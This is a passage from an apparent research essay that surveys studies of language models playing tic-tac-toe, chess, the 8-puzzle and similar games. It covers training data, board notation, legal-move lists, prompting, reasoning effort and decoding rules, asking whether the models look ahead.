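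| Model (as of February 2026) | Game Arena chess rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
| Grok 4 | 773 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 |

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues evaluated the positions with a chess engine and found the models roughly level in the opening but far apart by the middle of the game. Only about 10–20% of the weaker models' illegal moves came in the first half of the game. Recorded games repeat each other mostly in the opening, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that models have memorised the standard openings. Later positions are mostly new, so a model has to generalise from the records or calculate.

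Repeating the tournament from 20 other openings barely changed the ranking. But these were the most popular two-ply openings on Lichess, so the positions were still well recorded. Starting from positions that people rarely reach would test the hypothesis better.

The size of the gaps is harder to explain with a simple version of the hypothesis. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to an expected score above 99%, even though Google and Anthropic had access to the same public games. Google may have used more of them or trained its models on chess differently. The Gemini models may instead calculate better in writing, but if so, that advantage doesn't carry over to every game. In Game Arena's poker matches, Gemini 3 Pro lost money overall and GPT-5.2 came first, though poker also requires guessing at hidden cards.

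### What training on a game adds

A more direct test is to train a model on game data and see whether its play improves. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had played worse than the random player. They trained it first on text about chess rules and tactics, then on good moves from ChessArena games and the reasoning behind them, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a chess engine's evaluations. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, above every other model that was not designed to reason at length but still far below Maia-1100. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from training on tic-tac-toe. Reinforcement learning on the game raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 1% to 75%, while training on mathematics alone raised it only to 4%.

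The trained Qwen model depended heavily on the list of legal moves. Liu and colleagues compared the winning chances after its chosen move with the average over all legal moves, counting an illegal move as a certain loss. Its moves were 41% better than average with the list and 1% worse without it. Its legal moves alone were about 52% better than average with the list but only 13% better without it, so illegal moves explain only part of the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model relies on memorisation. It may also have trouble working out where the pieces can go, which the list shows.

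Ruoss and colleagues went much further, with a network that had never seen any ordinary text. They had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move in the positions from their 10 million games, which gave 15.3 billion scored moves and would take a single machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the scores. Given a position $P$ and a move $m$, the network outputs a probability $p_i$ for each of 128 ranges of winning chance, and the estimated value of the move is

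$$\hat Q(P,m)=\sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i(P,m)\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the winning chance that range $i$ stands for. A small program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value. The program therefore compares the moves, but it never looks at a later position. Any calculation of the opponent's replies has to happen inside the network.

| Player | Search program | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
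|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | 1755 | 66.5% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's policy network | no | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the scores | yes | 2713 | 99.8% |

Against people, the largest transformer reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895. Its rating against programs is lower, perhaps partly because people resign lost games that a program would play on. Playing on helps against this network because it is bad at finishing won games. A forced mate in three moves and one in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network does not favor the faster one and may switch between plans until it allows a draw. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. The network also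 does not receive earlier positions as input, so separate code has to help it avoid draws by repetition. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes.

The amount of training data mattered a great deal. The larger networks overfitted when trained on only 10,000 games, and puzzle accuracy rose as the number of games increased. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict only the engine's top-ranked move. These solved 66% of puzzles, compared with 83% for networks trained on the scores of all moves. Most of that gap disappeared when both kinds were trained on the same number of examples.

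Another way to supply the missing data is to attach a network already trained on it. Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a language model of about 4 billion parameters, by connecting Leela's network to a small general model. The general model can read Leela's activations at many layers while it writes an analysis and names a move. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, from "which pieces are on this file?" to questions about positions several moves later. Then they trained the whole model on about 8,400 analyses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, followed by seven rounds of training on improved versions of its own analyses. Queen's final rating was 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on Lichess.

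When they replaced Leela's network with a list of the pieces and their squares, the rating was 514. This is not directly comparable with 2697, because they made the replacement before the seven rounds, when the full model had only reached 1782. A rating of 514 is also the score for losing all 32 games, so the true strength could be lower. Even compared with 1782, the gap is very large. The version without Leela had the same information about the board, the same questions and the same analyses, but lacked what Leela had learned from its own training games.

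Yet Queen also fell to 514 when Bhaskar and colleagues kept Leela's network but left out the training questions about the board. The network still contained the chess knowledge, but the language model hadn't learned to use it. GPT-4 may have had a similar problem, since it made illegal moves and played badly in chat even though its training had included strong chess games. Weak play can therefore mean that a model can't use the knowledge it has, even when it was trained on plenty of data.

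### A player who can search needs only the rules

Minimax doesn't need game records, only the legal moves, the position after each one and the result of a finished game, all of which the rules supply. So if a model could search any small game whose rules it knows, a lack of tic-tac-toe records would not explain its losses. On this view, anyone who blames missing data is accepting that the model lacks this general ability to search. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt* similarly took GPT's uneven chess as a sign that it has to learn each thing separately and transfers skills poorly.

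Models do fail even when they are given the rules. GPT-4 misplayed a chess variant that King invented and explained to it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested how accurately four models could apply formally stated rules. On one measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95% on ordinary checkers and at least 90% on versions with a new goal or compulsory jumps, but 0% on two versions called "small" and "tiny". The data hypothesis predicts this pattern, since a smaller board has a smaller game tree but presumably fewer recorded games. But the small versions may also state their rules differently, and applying rules correctly is only the first step in playing well.

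Newer models do better when given only the rules. *Witness* (2026) used puzzle games whose rules the player normally has to discover by experiment. When the prompt stated the rules, Claude Opus 5 solved every level it attempted, in all 40 runs. When general advice of the same length replaced the rules, it scored 34 points lower. A second model responded very differently to the rules. These games are not known to involve an opponent, so success doesn't require minimax, but it shows that at least one model can turn unfamiliar rules into a solution without thousands of recorded games. In Rada and Lisý's study, a recent model played disguised tic-tac-toe almost perfectly while seldom naming the game, which supports the same conclusion.

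These models take many actions or write many steps before answering, which makes a general procedure much easier to apply. A model that writes out a search can reread the rules before each step. A network that looks ahead in a single pass has to generate the moves in its layers, using weights that training has already fixed. If those weights represent how a bishop moves, they do not help the network play Connect Four. Internal lookahead may therefore be specific to the games a network has practised, even if written search is general. A loss at an unpractised game would then be good evidence against a general internal search, but poor evidence against lookahead in chess.

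### Data that teach moves and data that teach a procedure

"More game data" can mean several things. Take the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, with X on 1 and 9, O on 5, and O to move. Training examples from it could look like this:

| Kind of data | What the example contains |
|---|---|
| Game record | O played 2 (or, from a careless player, 3) |
| Scored moves | 2 draws, 3 loses |
| Rules in action | The board after O plays 3 |
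| Worked search | If O plays 3, X blocks at 7 and threatens both 4 and 8, so O should play 2 |

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct probably learned chess from game records. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on moves scored by Stockfish, which are much richer data because each score is the result of a search. The training data include that score but none of the lines Stockfish searched to reach it.

Training on a game's rules can give a model accurate knowledge of the game without making it play well. In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025), training raised a language model's accuracy at predicting the next board in Go from 0% to 99.44%, a hard task because one stone can capture a large group. But the researchers judged that teaching the model to play Go by supervised learning would take too many resources, so they tested only tasks such as this one. Predicting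 the next board is one component of search, which also requires comparing the boards and working backward.

Queen's later training comes closest to teaching a procedure. In each round, the model proposes three moves and writes an analysis of the position after each. Another language model merges the three into one analysis of the original position that explains why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. Bhaskar and colleagues compare the new main line with the old one at the first move where they differ, and discard the new analysis if its move there is worse. The next version trains on the remaining analyses and learns to write immediately what the previous version needed several analyses to find. Repeating this seven times added 915 rating points.

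However, the kind of training data doesn't determine what a network learns. Saparov and colleagues' transformers learned to search graphs without seeing any step-by-step examples of a search. A model can also learn to write convincing analyses without using them to choose its moves. Training on scored chess positions might produce lookahead, a large stock of patterns, or some of each.

### Strong play is not proof of lookahead

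Ruoss and colleagues found that only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorised answers cannot explain their network's strength. They conclude that training distilled an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation into the network. But a network can approximate the result of a search without following its steps. It could recognise that a certain arrangement of king, rook and pawns usually loses, much as a player can use the rule for Nim to identify a lost position without considering future moves.

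The puzzle results can't distinguish between these possibilities. To solve a puzzle, the network has to find every move of the solution, but it sees the updated board before each one. It could find them by judging each move well from the patterns on the board, and Ruoss and colleagues attribute its success to good value estimates. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight and 81% with sixteen, and then stopped improving. Extra layers would help a network whether it calculates ahead in successive layers or recognises complicated patterns.

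Unfamiliar positions are a stricter test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer that still chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It also adapted somewhat to Chess960, in which the pieces start in a random order behind the pawns, but was weaker there than programs that search explicitly. Changing the starting position doesn't weaken a program that searches, so if the network became weaker relative to those programs in Chess960, that would suggest it depends on familiar patterns. Its being weaker in Chess960 doesn't show this by itself, because similar networks are also weaker than search programs in ordinary chess.

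The models' written analyses don't settle the question either. Google's Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, credits the Gemini models' chess to pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than brute-force calculation, and describes their written thoughts as drawing on familiar ideas such as king safety. Those thoughts may not reveal everything the network computes. Queen's results show that a model can choose a good move and still explain it badly. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but its whole predicted line did so only 68.8% of the time. About a quarter of its sound first moves came with a faulty continuation, compared with about a fifth for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose sound first moves less often.

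Bhaskar and colleagues say their training improves Queen's "implicit search and look-ahead capabilities", but they measured its moves and predicted lines and didn't examine its activations. Even if Queen looks ahead, the lookahead might happen in Leela's network, which was there from the start. Jenner and colleagues' patching experiments provide much more direct evidence of lookahead in that network than any rating could.

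## Board notation and keeping track of the position

One possible reason GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played badly after an absurd opening is that it had lost track of the board. The same could happen in tic-tac-toe. A language model receives the board as a string of tokens and has to work out which mark is on which square before it can look ahead.

### One position in three notations

A prompt could present the position from the first section in any of these ways:

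```
Drawn grid       List of squares     Move history

 X | 2 | 3       X: 1, 9             1, 5, 9
---+---+---      O: 5
 4 | O | 6       O to move
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

The model receives the drawn grid as one long row of characters. Square 2 comes four characters after square 1, but square 4, directly below square 1, comes 23 characters after it, and the centre square comes 27 after it. The distance itself is harmless, because attention can reach a distant token as easily as a near one. But nothing in the text identifies squares 1 and 4 as neighbours, so the network must have learned how such drawings work. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch between grid and text "serialization friction" in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*.

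To use the list of squares, the model must have learned all eight lines, such as 3, 5 and 7, and must find the empty squares by elimination, but it has no layout to decode.

The move history omits even the marks, so the model has to infer that X made the first and third moves and that it is O's turn. That is easy in tic-tac-toe, where marks never move. In Connect Four, a move is recorded only as a column, and the disc's height depends on how many discs are already in that column. In chess, the model has to track every piece as it moves and remove the captured ones.

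*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compares playing from a move list to playing blindfolded, and reports that an early ChatGPT made legal moves for about 20 to 30 moves before its play broke down. Willison (2024) describes a prompt that has the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next, to help it reconstruct the board. But GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reliably made legal moves from move lists alone, so at least one model could recover the position well enough to play legally without writing anything out.

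A prompt can also combine notations. *Skill Issue* (2026) shows the model a numbered tic-tac-toe grid and lists the free squares, which should prevent most illegal moves. Keeping track of the position is hardly a problem in Nim, because the position is just a few numbers. That may be another reason Rada and Lisý found that models handled Nim more reliably than tic-tac-toe.

### When tokens and squares don't match

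A tokenizer may merge parts of neighbouring squares into one token, so that two rows of equal length become different numbers of tokens. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) found this in grid puzzles drawn with text characters. They rewrote the puzzles as comma-separated integers, which keeps tokens and squares aligned, but no notation was best for every puzzle. With the integers, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 58% to 95% on Bridges, a puzzle about linking islands, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 44% to 18% on Undead, which involves lines of sight through mirrors.

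Merging several characters into one token can even improve accuracy. *Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) asked models which quarter of a grid of dots contained an X. With spaces between the dots, the OpenAI tokenizer made each dot a separate token. Without spaces, it merged up to 32 dots into one token, and accuracy rose, probably because the models had less to count.

### Judging a board and playing on it

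In May 2024, Somani tested whether GPT-4o and Claude Opus could read a tic-tac-toe board, after winning every game against them. The models had to label 100 random boards as won by X, won by O, drawn or unfinished, though Somani points out that the set contained no drawn boards. GPT-4o labelled 92% correctly and Opus 53%.

Misreading could therefore explain Opus's losses much better than GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o misread 8% of boards, independently each time, it would get through a four-move game without misreading any about 72% of the time, which is too often for misreading to explain why it lost every game. Opus would do so only 8% of the time. Both estimates are rough, because a model can read a board correctly and still give the wrong label. Choosing a move also requires noticing lines that need one more mark, not just finished lines.

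Bai and colleagues separated reading errors from reasoning errors more directly. In the test with the X, the models often misplaced the X but then usually named the correct quarter for where they had placed it. When the models had to name the letters closest to and farthest from an X, they made more mistakes in the calculation itself, about half of all errors. In word searches, the models did best with words running left to right and worst with words running upward. If games are similar, a model that misreads boards should miss more wins in columns than in rows.

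### Larger boards

Most of Bai and colleagues' grids were far larger than a tic-tac-toe board, and some were 300 squares wide. Lo and colleagues used smaller grids and trained two closely related models on the same tasks, a text model with 9 billion parameters and a model that takes images as input. One task was Conway's Game of Life, in which each square's next state depends on its eight neighbours. The text model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on four-by-four grids to 46.6% on eight-by-eight grids, while the image model's stayed above 99.7%.

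The image model had an extra component for vision, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that layout caused the difference. Lo and colleagues therefore tried another task, swapping the rows and columns of a matrix, and gave the image model a picture of the matrix written as running text. The image model did worse than the text model, so the two-dimensional layout seems to matter more than whether the input is an image.

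Models should find three-by-three boards much easier to read than larger ones. In *Grid2Matrix* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash copied every three-by-three grid of colours correctly from an image. On nine-by-nine grids, GPT-5 mini never got a whole grid right, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 97.3% of the time. Models may make different errors when they read a board as text, but these results make misreading a more plausible explanation for losses at Connect Four, which has 42 squares, than at tic-tac-toe.

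### Supplying the legal moves

A model given a list of legal moves doesn't have to work out which moves are possible. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues had models play against an opponent that moves at random. Normally, a model could request the board and the list of legal moves before each move. The table shows how changing this affected two reasoning models, both set to low effort. A score of 50 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and each score comes from 30 games.

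| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| No list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |

Removing the list lowered Grok 3 Mini's score by 25 points but raised o4-mini's by 13. With 30 games, the standard error of a score can be as large as 9 points, so o4-mini's improvement may be due to chance. Having one fewer action to choose from may also have helped, since o4-mini did best when everything was in the prompt and it only had to move.

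Changing the board notation also affected only one of the two models. Kolasani and colleagues replaced the usual chess symbols with letters in one test and used FEN in another. FEN is a compact notation in which digits give the number of empty squares, so the tic-tac-toe position would be written in that style as X2/1O1/2X. With FEN, o4-mini scored 95.0, while Grok 3 Mini scored 63.3, about the same as before.

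Weaker models can depend entirely on being given a list of legal moves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. Without the list, the models learned nothing useful. Before this training, the researchers also gave the models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position. Accuracy was 0%. The test was severe because the answer had to be a complete position in FEN, but the result suggests that these models could not have looked ahead reliably in writing.

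Hwang and colleagues also found that giving the position or the full move history in the prompt made little difference. The notation for the moves mattered much more. The models learned well with the notation people use, such as Nf3, but far less with the one chess programs use, such as g1f3. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the first is much more common in training text. If so, part of the difference comes from a lack of training text in the second notation.

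The largest reported benefit from giving a model a list of legal moves comes from ChessBench, a benchmark of how well language models play chess. According to a summary of the results written by Anthropic's Claude and posted in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), the list raised the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The summary omits the version of Opus and the test procedure, so the figures are hard to generalise. They are also hard to interpret, because 27% of the model's moves were still illegal when it only had to copy one from the list. Those failures can't come from trouble working out the legal moves, and similar failures may have contributed to the low share of legal moves without the list.

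The longer version of the summary, *ChessBench* (2026), attributes weak play to losing track of the board and calls the problem "architectural, not a lack of data". Its results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable at making legal moves, with illegal moves in at most 8.5% of its games, but it was rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The summary also notes that the benefit of the list does not show whether the model lacks a lasting representation of the board or only struggles to derive legal moves from it.

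### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest take 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 of these positions, spread evenly over five levels of difficulty. The models received the board as three bracketed rows of numbers and could not run code.

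At first, the models had to give the whole sequence of moves in one reply. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when the prompt contained only the rules, and 30% when it also contained three worked examples of a simple search. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama none, mostly because they made invalid moves.

Next, Schepanowski and Ling let the models retry failed puzzles up to three times, starting from the last valid position. They also told the models what the error was and how long the shortest solution was. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%, and it used an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens per solved puzzle. Gemini and GPT-5 mini reached 18%, but they did just as well with retries alone, so the hints apparently added little for them.

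Finally, a program kept track of the board and listed the valid moves. The model picked one, the program carried it out, and a new call began with the updated board. The models had up to 50 moves per puzzle, but none solved any. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, Gemini in 92% and Llama in 86%. GPT-5 mini usually ran out of moves. It made nearly 47 valid moves on average, which brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places.

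Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are valid. Invalid moves clearly weren't the only obstacle, but the new procedure also made planning harder. Each call gave the model only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move, so it could not continue a plan from an earlier call or check which positions it had already visited.

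A model that found the shortest solution on every call would still succeed, because each move would bring it one step closer to the goal. But a model that found a correct but longer solution each time could keep switching between plans and undo its own progress, as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network sometimes did in won positions. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the same puzzles when it could write the whole sequence at once, so its score of zero can't mean it was unable to plan a solution in writing. A fairer test would keep the program but let the model see its earlier moves and plans.

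### Errors that remain when the position is secure

Misreading the board can explain why a model makes illegal moves, or overlooks a line and misses a win or a block. Such errors should be more common on larger boards and should change when the same position appears in another notation. But models also make many mistakes when they have reliable access to the position.

In *LLM Chess*, Qwen2.5-Max could request the board and the legal moves at every turn. It never lost a game through an invalid action, yet it drew 29 of its 30 games against the random player and lost the other. With the same help, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31% of its moves, where a blunder is a move that reduces the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The reasoning model o4-mini, at medium effort, blundered on 4%. Notation can't easily explain that difference, since both models had the same information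 available.

The same is true of puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 a program that kept track of the board in 50 hard Bridges puzzles. The share of valid boards rose from 50% to 100%, but the share of solved puzzles rose only from 40% to 46%, or to 50% when the program also reported which islands were connected. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the layout, not reasoning about them. That seems too strong, because the model still failed half the puzzles even with the connection information, and five extra solutions out of 50 could be chance.

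Their other experiment points more toward planning failures. They gave the model a partial solution to continue and planted errors in it. Corrupting the most recent drawings of the board lowered accuracy on Bridges by 7.8 points, while starting the model down a wrong path lowered it by 20.8. The model could partly repair a corrupted drawing by checking it against the list of moves, but it often failed to abandon a bad plan.

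A simple way to check whether a model misreads a tic-tac-toe board is to give it the same position in several notations and have it list the marks before choosing a move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* does part of this check by testing models on both descriptions in words and drawn boards. If a model playing O lists the marks correctly and still takes the losing corner in every notation, misreading is an unlikely cause, but that alone doesn't show that the model lacks lookahead.

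## Prompts, reasoning budgets and choosing the most likely move

A model that copies the board correctly but takes the losing corner might find the side square under other conditions. A bare request for a move, a small reasoning budget or the rule for picking the output could each hide the model's ability. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out such an ability. The best evidence comes from studies that test the same model and vary only how it is asked for a move.

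### Changing the prompt

Early results were mixed, and the models tested, from 2023 and 2024, are now mostly of historical interest. *GameBench* (2024) used games about which little strategy advice exists in training text. GPT-4 without special prompting did worse than a random player. Chain of thought gave the best results of any method, though people still beat every model. In *GTBench* (2024), GPT-4 with chain of thought had the best score against a random player across four board games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Against Monte Carlo tree search, every model lost nearly every match under every prompting method.

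*LMAct* (2024) put expert games in the prompt as worked examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash still lost nearly every chess game, averaging between −1.00 and −0.96 on a scale where −1 means losing every game. Its scores stayed in that range across all 16 prompt formats, which varied the board notation, the legal-move list and the request for written reasoning. Examples did help GPT-5-Thinking in Schepanowski and Ling's 8-puzzle tests.

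Prompting a model to check for threats helps only if it checks correctly. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes a tic-tac-toe agent that first prompts a language model for an assessment, then uses the reply to decide whether to request a winning move or a defensive one. The model sometimes rated a move as bad even though it would have blocked the opponent from winning.

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi searched for a better prompt using a program that examines a model's failures and rewrites the prompt. The best prompt it found improved Qwen3-8B's tic-tac-toe, but the model still played much worse than a simple program that only takes immediate wins and blocks immediate losses. The prompt also made the model's play so repetitive that 200 games against minimax included only two distinct games.

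Rada and Lisý got a larger gain by giving GPT-5 nano a memory. The model reviewed its own moves after each practice game against minimax, and it condensed these reviews into about twenty general rules. The prompt for each later move contained the rules and the eight most similar cases from past games. After 100 practice games, the model chose an optimal move 97% of the time, compared with 84% for a single request at the same reasoning effort. It also wrote fewer tokens per move, and its weights had not changed.

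Part of this gain may come from looking up answers, since the same positions come up repeatedly against a perfect opponent and the memory almost always retrieved the stored position when one recurred. Adding the general rules, which are less likely to supply stored answers, raised the share of drawn games from 83% to 87%.

With the first version of its memory, adapted from a question-answering system, the model never drew a game. Most games ended in invalid moves or replies that the software couldn't read. A stricter message format and better selection of past cases raised the same model's draw rate to 82%. Similar problems affect chess results. In *LLM Chess*, failures to follow instructions ended 72% of games for non-reasoning models and 24% for reasoning models.

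### Changing the reasoning budget

Rada and Lisý also varied only the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. The table gives the share of optimal tic-tac-toe moves against minimax, excluding positions where every move is equally good.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano: optimal moves | 73% | 84% | 88% |
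| GPT-5 nano: tokens per move | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini: optimal moves | 76% | 89% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini: tokens per move | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

Each model made less than half as many mistakes at high effort as at low effort, so many of the low-effort mistakes don't reflect a limit on what the model can do when it writes out its reasoning. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. Even the setting that used the fewest tokens used 351 per move, so none of these figures measures what a model can do in a single forward pass.

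More reasoning doesn't always help. Sha and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B identical prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and collected eight answers for each of 200 positions per game. With reasoning on, accuracy rose substantially in ordinary tic-tac-toe but fell or barely changed in the three TTT-Bench variants. In nearly every comparison, the model's eight answers also varied less. Sha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model starts with a slight preference for one move and becomes certain of it while writing out its reasoning. If so, reasoning would make a model more consistent whether its first inclination was right or wrong.

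### When the most likely move is wrong

Suppose a network gives the best move a probability of 40%, a natural-looking mistake 45%, and an occupied square 15%. Greedy decoding picks the mistake every time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities picks the best move four times in ten. Someone who saw only the greedy games could not tell that the network gave the best move almost as much probability as the mistake.

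Greedy decoding can pick a losing move even when the network assigns most of the probability to good moves. In the tic-tac-toe position from the first section, O draws with any of four side squares and loses with either corner. If the network assigns 14% to each side square and 22% to each corner, the drawing moves total 56%, but greedy decoding picks a corner and loses.

Sampling, by contrast, can choose a worse move even when the model gives the best move the highest probability. If the best move has a 90% probability at each turn, greedy decoding always plays it, but sampling plays it four turns in a row only 66% of the time.

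Limiting the choice to legal moves removes the occupied square from the first example and rescales the remaining probabilities to 47% for the best move and 53% for the mistake, so greedy decoding still picks the mistake. The restriction shows how much weak play comes from illegal moves, but it can't change which legal move the network gives the highest probability.

Reading the probabilities directly is more informative than either decoding rule. If each move is one token, a single forward pass gives a probability for every move. Researchers should compare these probabilities with those of a player choosing at random. Such a player would choose a side square, which draws, 67% of the time from O's six options, so a model that put 56% on the side squares would show no sign of skill.

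Another method is to take many samples and count the position as solved if any of them is right. This measure is called pass@k. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) estimates it from $n$ samples, of which $c$ are right, as the average over questions of

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

and recommends it for testing whether correct reasoning exists anywhere in a model's output distribution.

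That is easy on a nine-square board. A model that gives the best move a 40% probability will find it at least once in eight samples 98% of the time, but a player choosing at random among six squares, only one of them right, will do so 77% of the time. Something also has to pick the right answer out of the eight. If minimax does that, the lookahead comes from minimax, and the pair would play well even if the model proposed moves almost at random. A majority vote needs no checker, but with enough samples it settles on the mistaken move that the model gives a 45% probability.

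Greedy decoding seems to miss good answers more often on some tasks than on others. In the tic-tac-toe games run by Carvalho and colleagues, GPT-4o did far better with some randomness than at temperature zero. Its most likely replies were apparently often bad, though a few bad replies repeated in game after game could also explain the gap.

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), changing the decoding method made almost no difference to how often the model wrote valid logical proofs. Taking 40 samples and choosing the proof with the most total probability gave 56% valid proofs, compared with 54.5% for greedy decoding. In the failures that the researchers inspected, the model had given the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one, so better decoding can't fix those failures.

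A different decoding rule may also give a model more computation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) found that PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, often answered without writing out any reasoning when it began with its most likely first token. Starting from a less likely token often led it to write out its reasoning and answer correctly. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, had hidden this ability, but the model used written steps to exercise it.

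### Right reasoning, wrong action

A model can also work out the right action in writing and then choose another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a task with no opponent. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of buttons with unknown average rewards. The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, to follow a standard rule called UCB. The rule scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the model presses that button more often. Untried buttons have an infinite score, so the model should press them first.

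In one of Schmied and colleagues' worked examples, green scores 2.41, red 1.45 and blue −0.91, while yellow and orange are untried. The rule requires pressing an untried button, such as yellow. A "greedy" agent, in their sense, presses green because it has the highest score so far.

They report that Gemma identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations, though the figures in their chart add up to 90%. When it had identified the right button, it pressed that button only 24% of the time, made the greedy choice 64% of the time and did something else the remaining 12%.

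This failure is narrower than it may seem. Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as greedy only when it differed from the right one. Untried buttons have infinite scores, so in every greedy error the model must have chosen a familiar button over an untried one. The model came close to UCB's performance when software made it try every button once at the start. Tic-tac-toe has no hidden rewards to discover, so the 64% figure doesn't apply there. But a wrong move in tic-tac-toe doesn't necessarily mean that the written analysis was wrong. Inside Leela, too, later layers sometimes override a correct move.

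The greedy choices in this experiment are short-sighted because the model ignores what it could learn for later presses. This is separate from greedy decoding, which Schmied and colleagues also used in their evaluations by setting the temperature to zero. Greedy decoding probably doesn't explain the result. They found that Gemma models put too much probability on buttons that had already given high rewards, so sampling would usually have made the same choice.

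Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train smaller Gemma models on the models' own written reasoning, with rewards based on the results of their actions. When the 2-billion-parameter model had ten buttons to choose from, the share it tried rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But their main measurement of that gap comes from the 27-billion-parameter model, and they trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, so that measurement doesn't show the gap closing.

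The same training had a large effect on tic-tac-toe. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the 2-billion model's average result against a random player rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against Monte Carlo tree search it rose from −0.95 to 0, the score for drawing every game. The paper describes 0.15 as winning 15% of games, but on this scale it is the share of wins minus the share of losses. The model moves first in the prompt printed in the paper. A random player who always moved first would average about 0.30 against another random player, so the model may have played worse than chance before this training.

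The trained model still depended on a list of legal moves, and training without one reached only 0.45. It could also write up to 256 tokens before each move. The improvement shows that even a very small language model can learn to play tic-tac-toe well with brief written reasoning. Because training changed the weights, it doesn't show that the original model had a hidden ability to play.

### What elicitation can show about one forward pass

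A single prompt that elicits lookahead can refute the claim that the model *cannot* look ahead, provided the prompt doesn't supply the lookahead itself. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model can still fairly discount a skill that appears only after careful prompting, because they need to know how the model plays when asked in the ordinary way.

The prompt "Think carefully" contains no information about tic-tac-toe, while "If the opponent holds two opposite corners, take a side" gives the answer to the position from the first section. "For each move, consider the opponent's best reply" falls between the two, since it describes minimax but leaves the model to carry it out. A prompt chosen from hundreds for its score on particular positions may indirectly contain their answers, so the test should use new positions.

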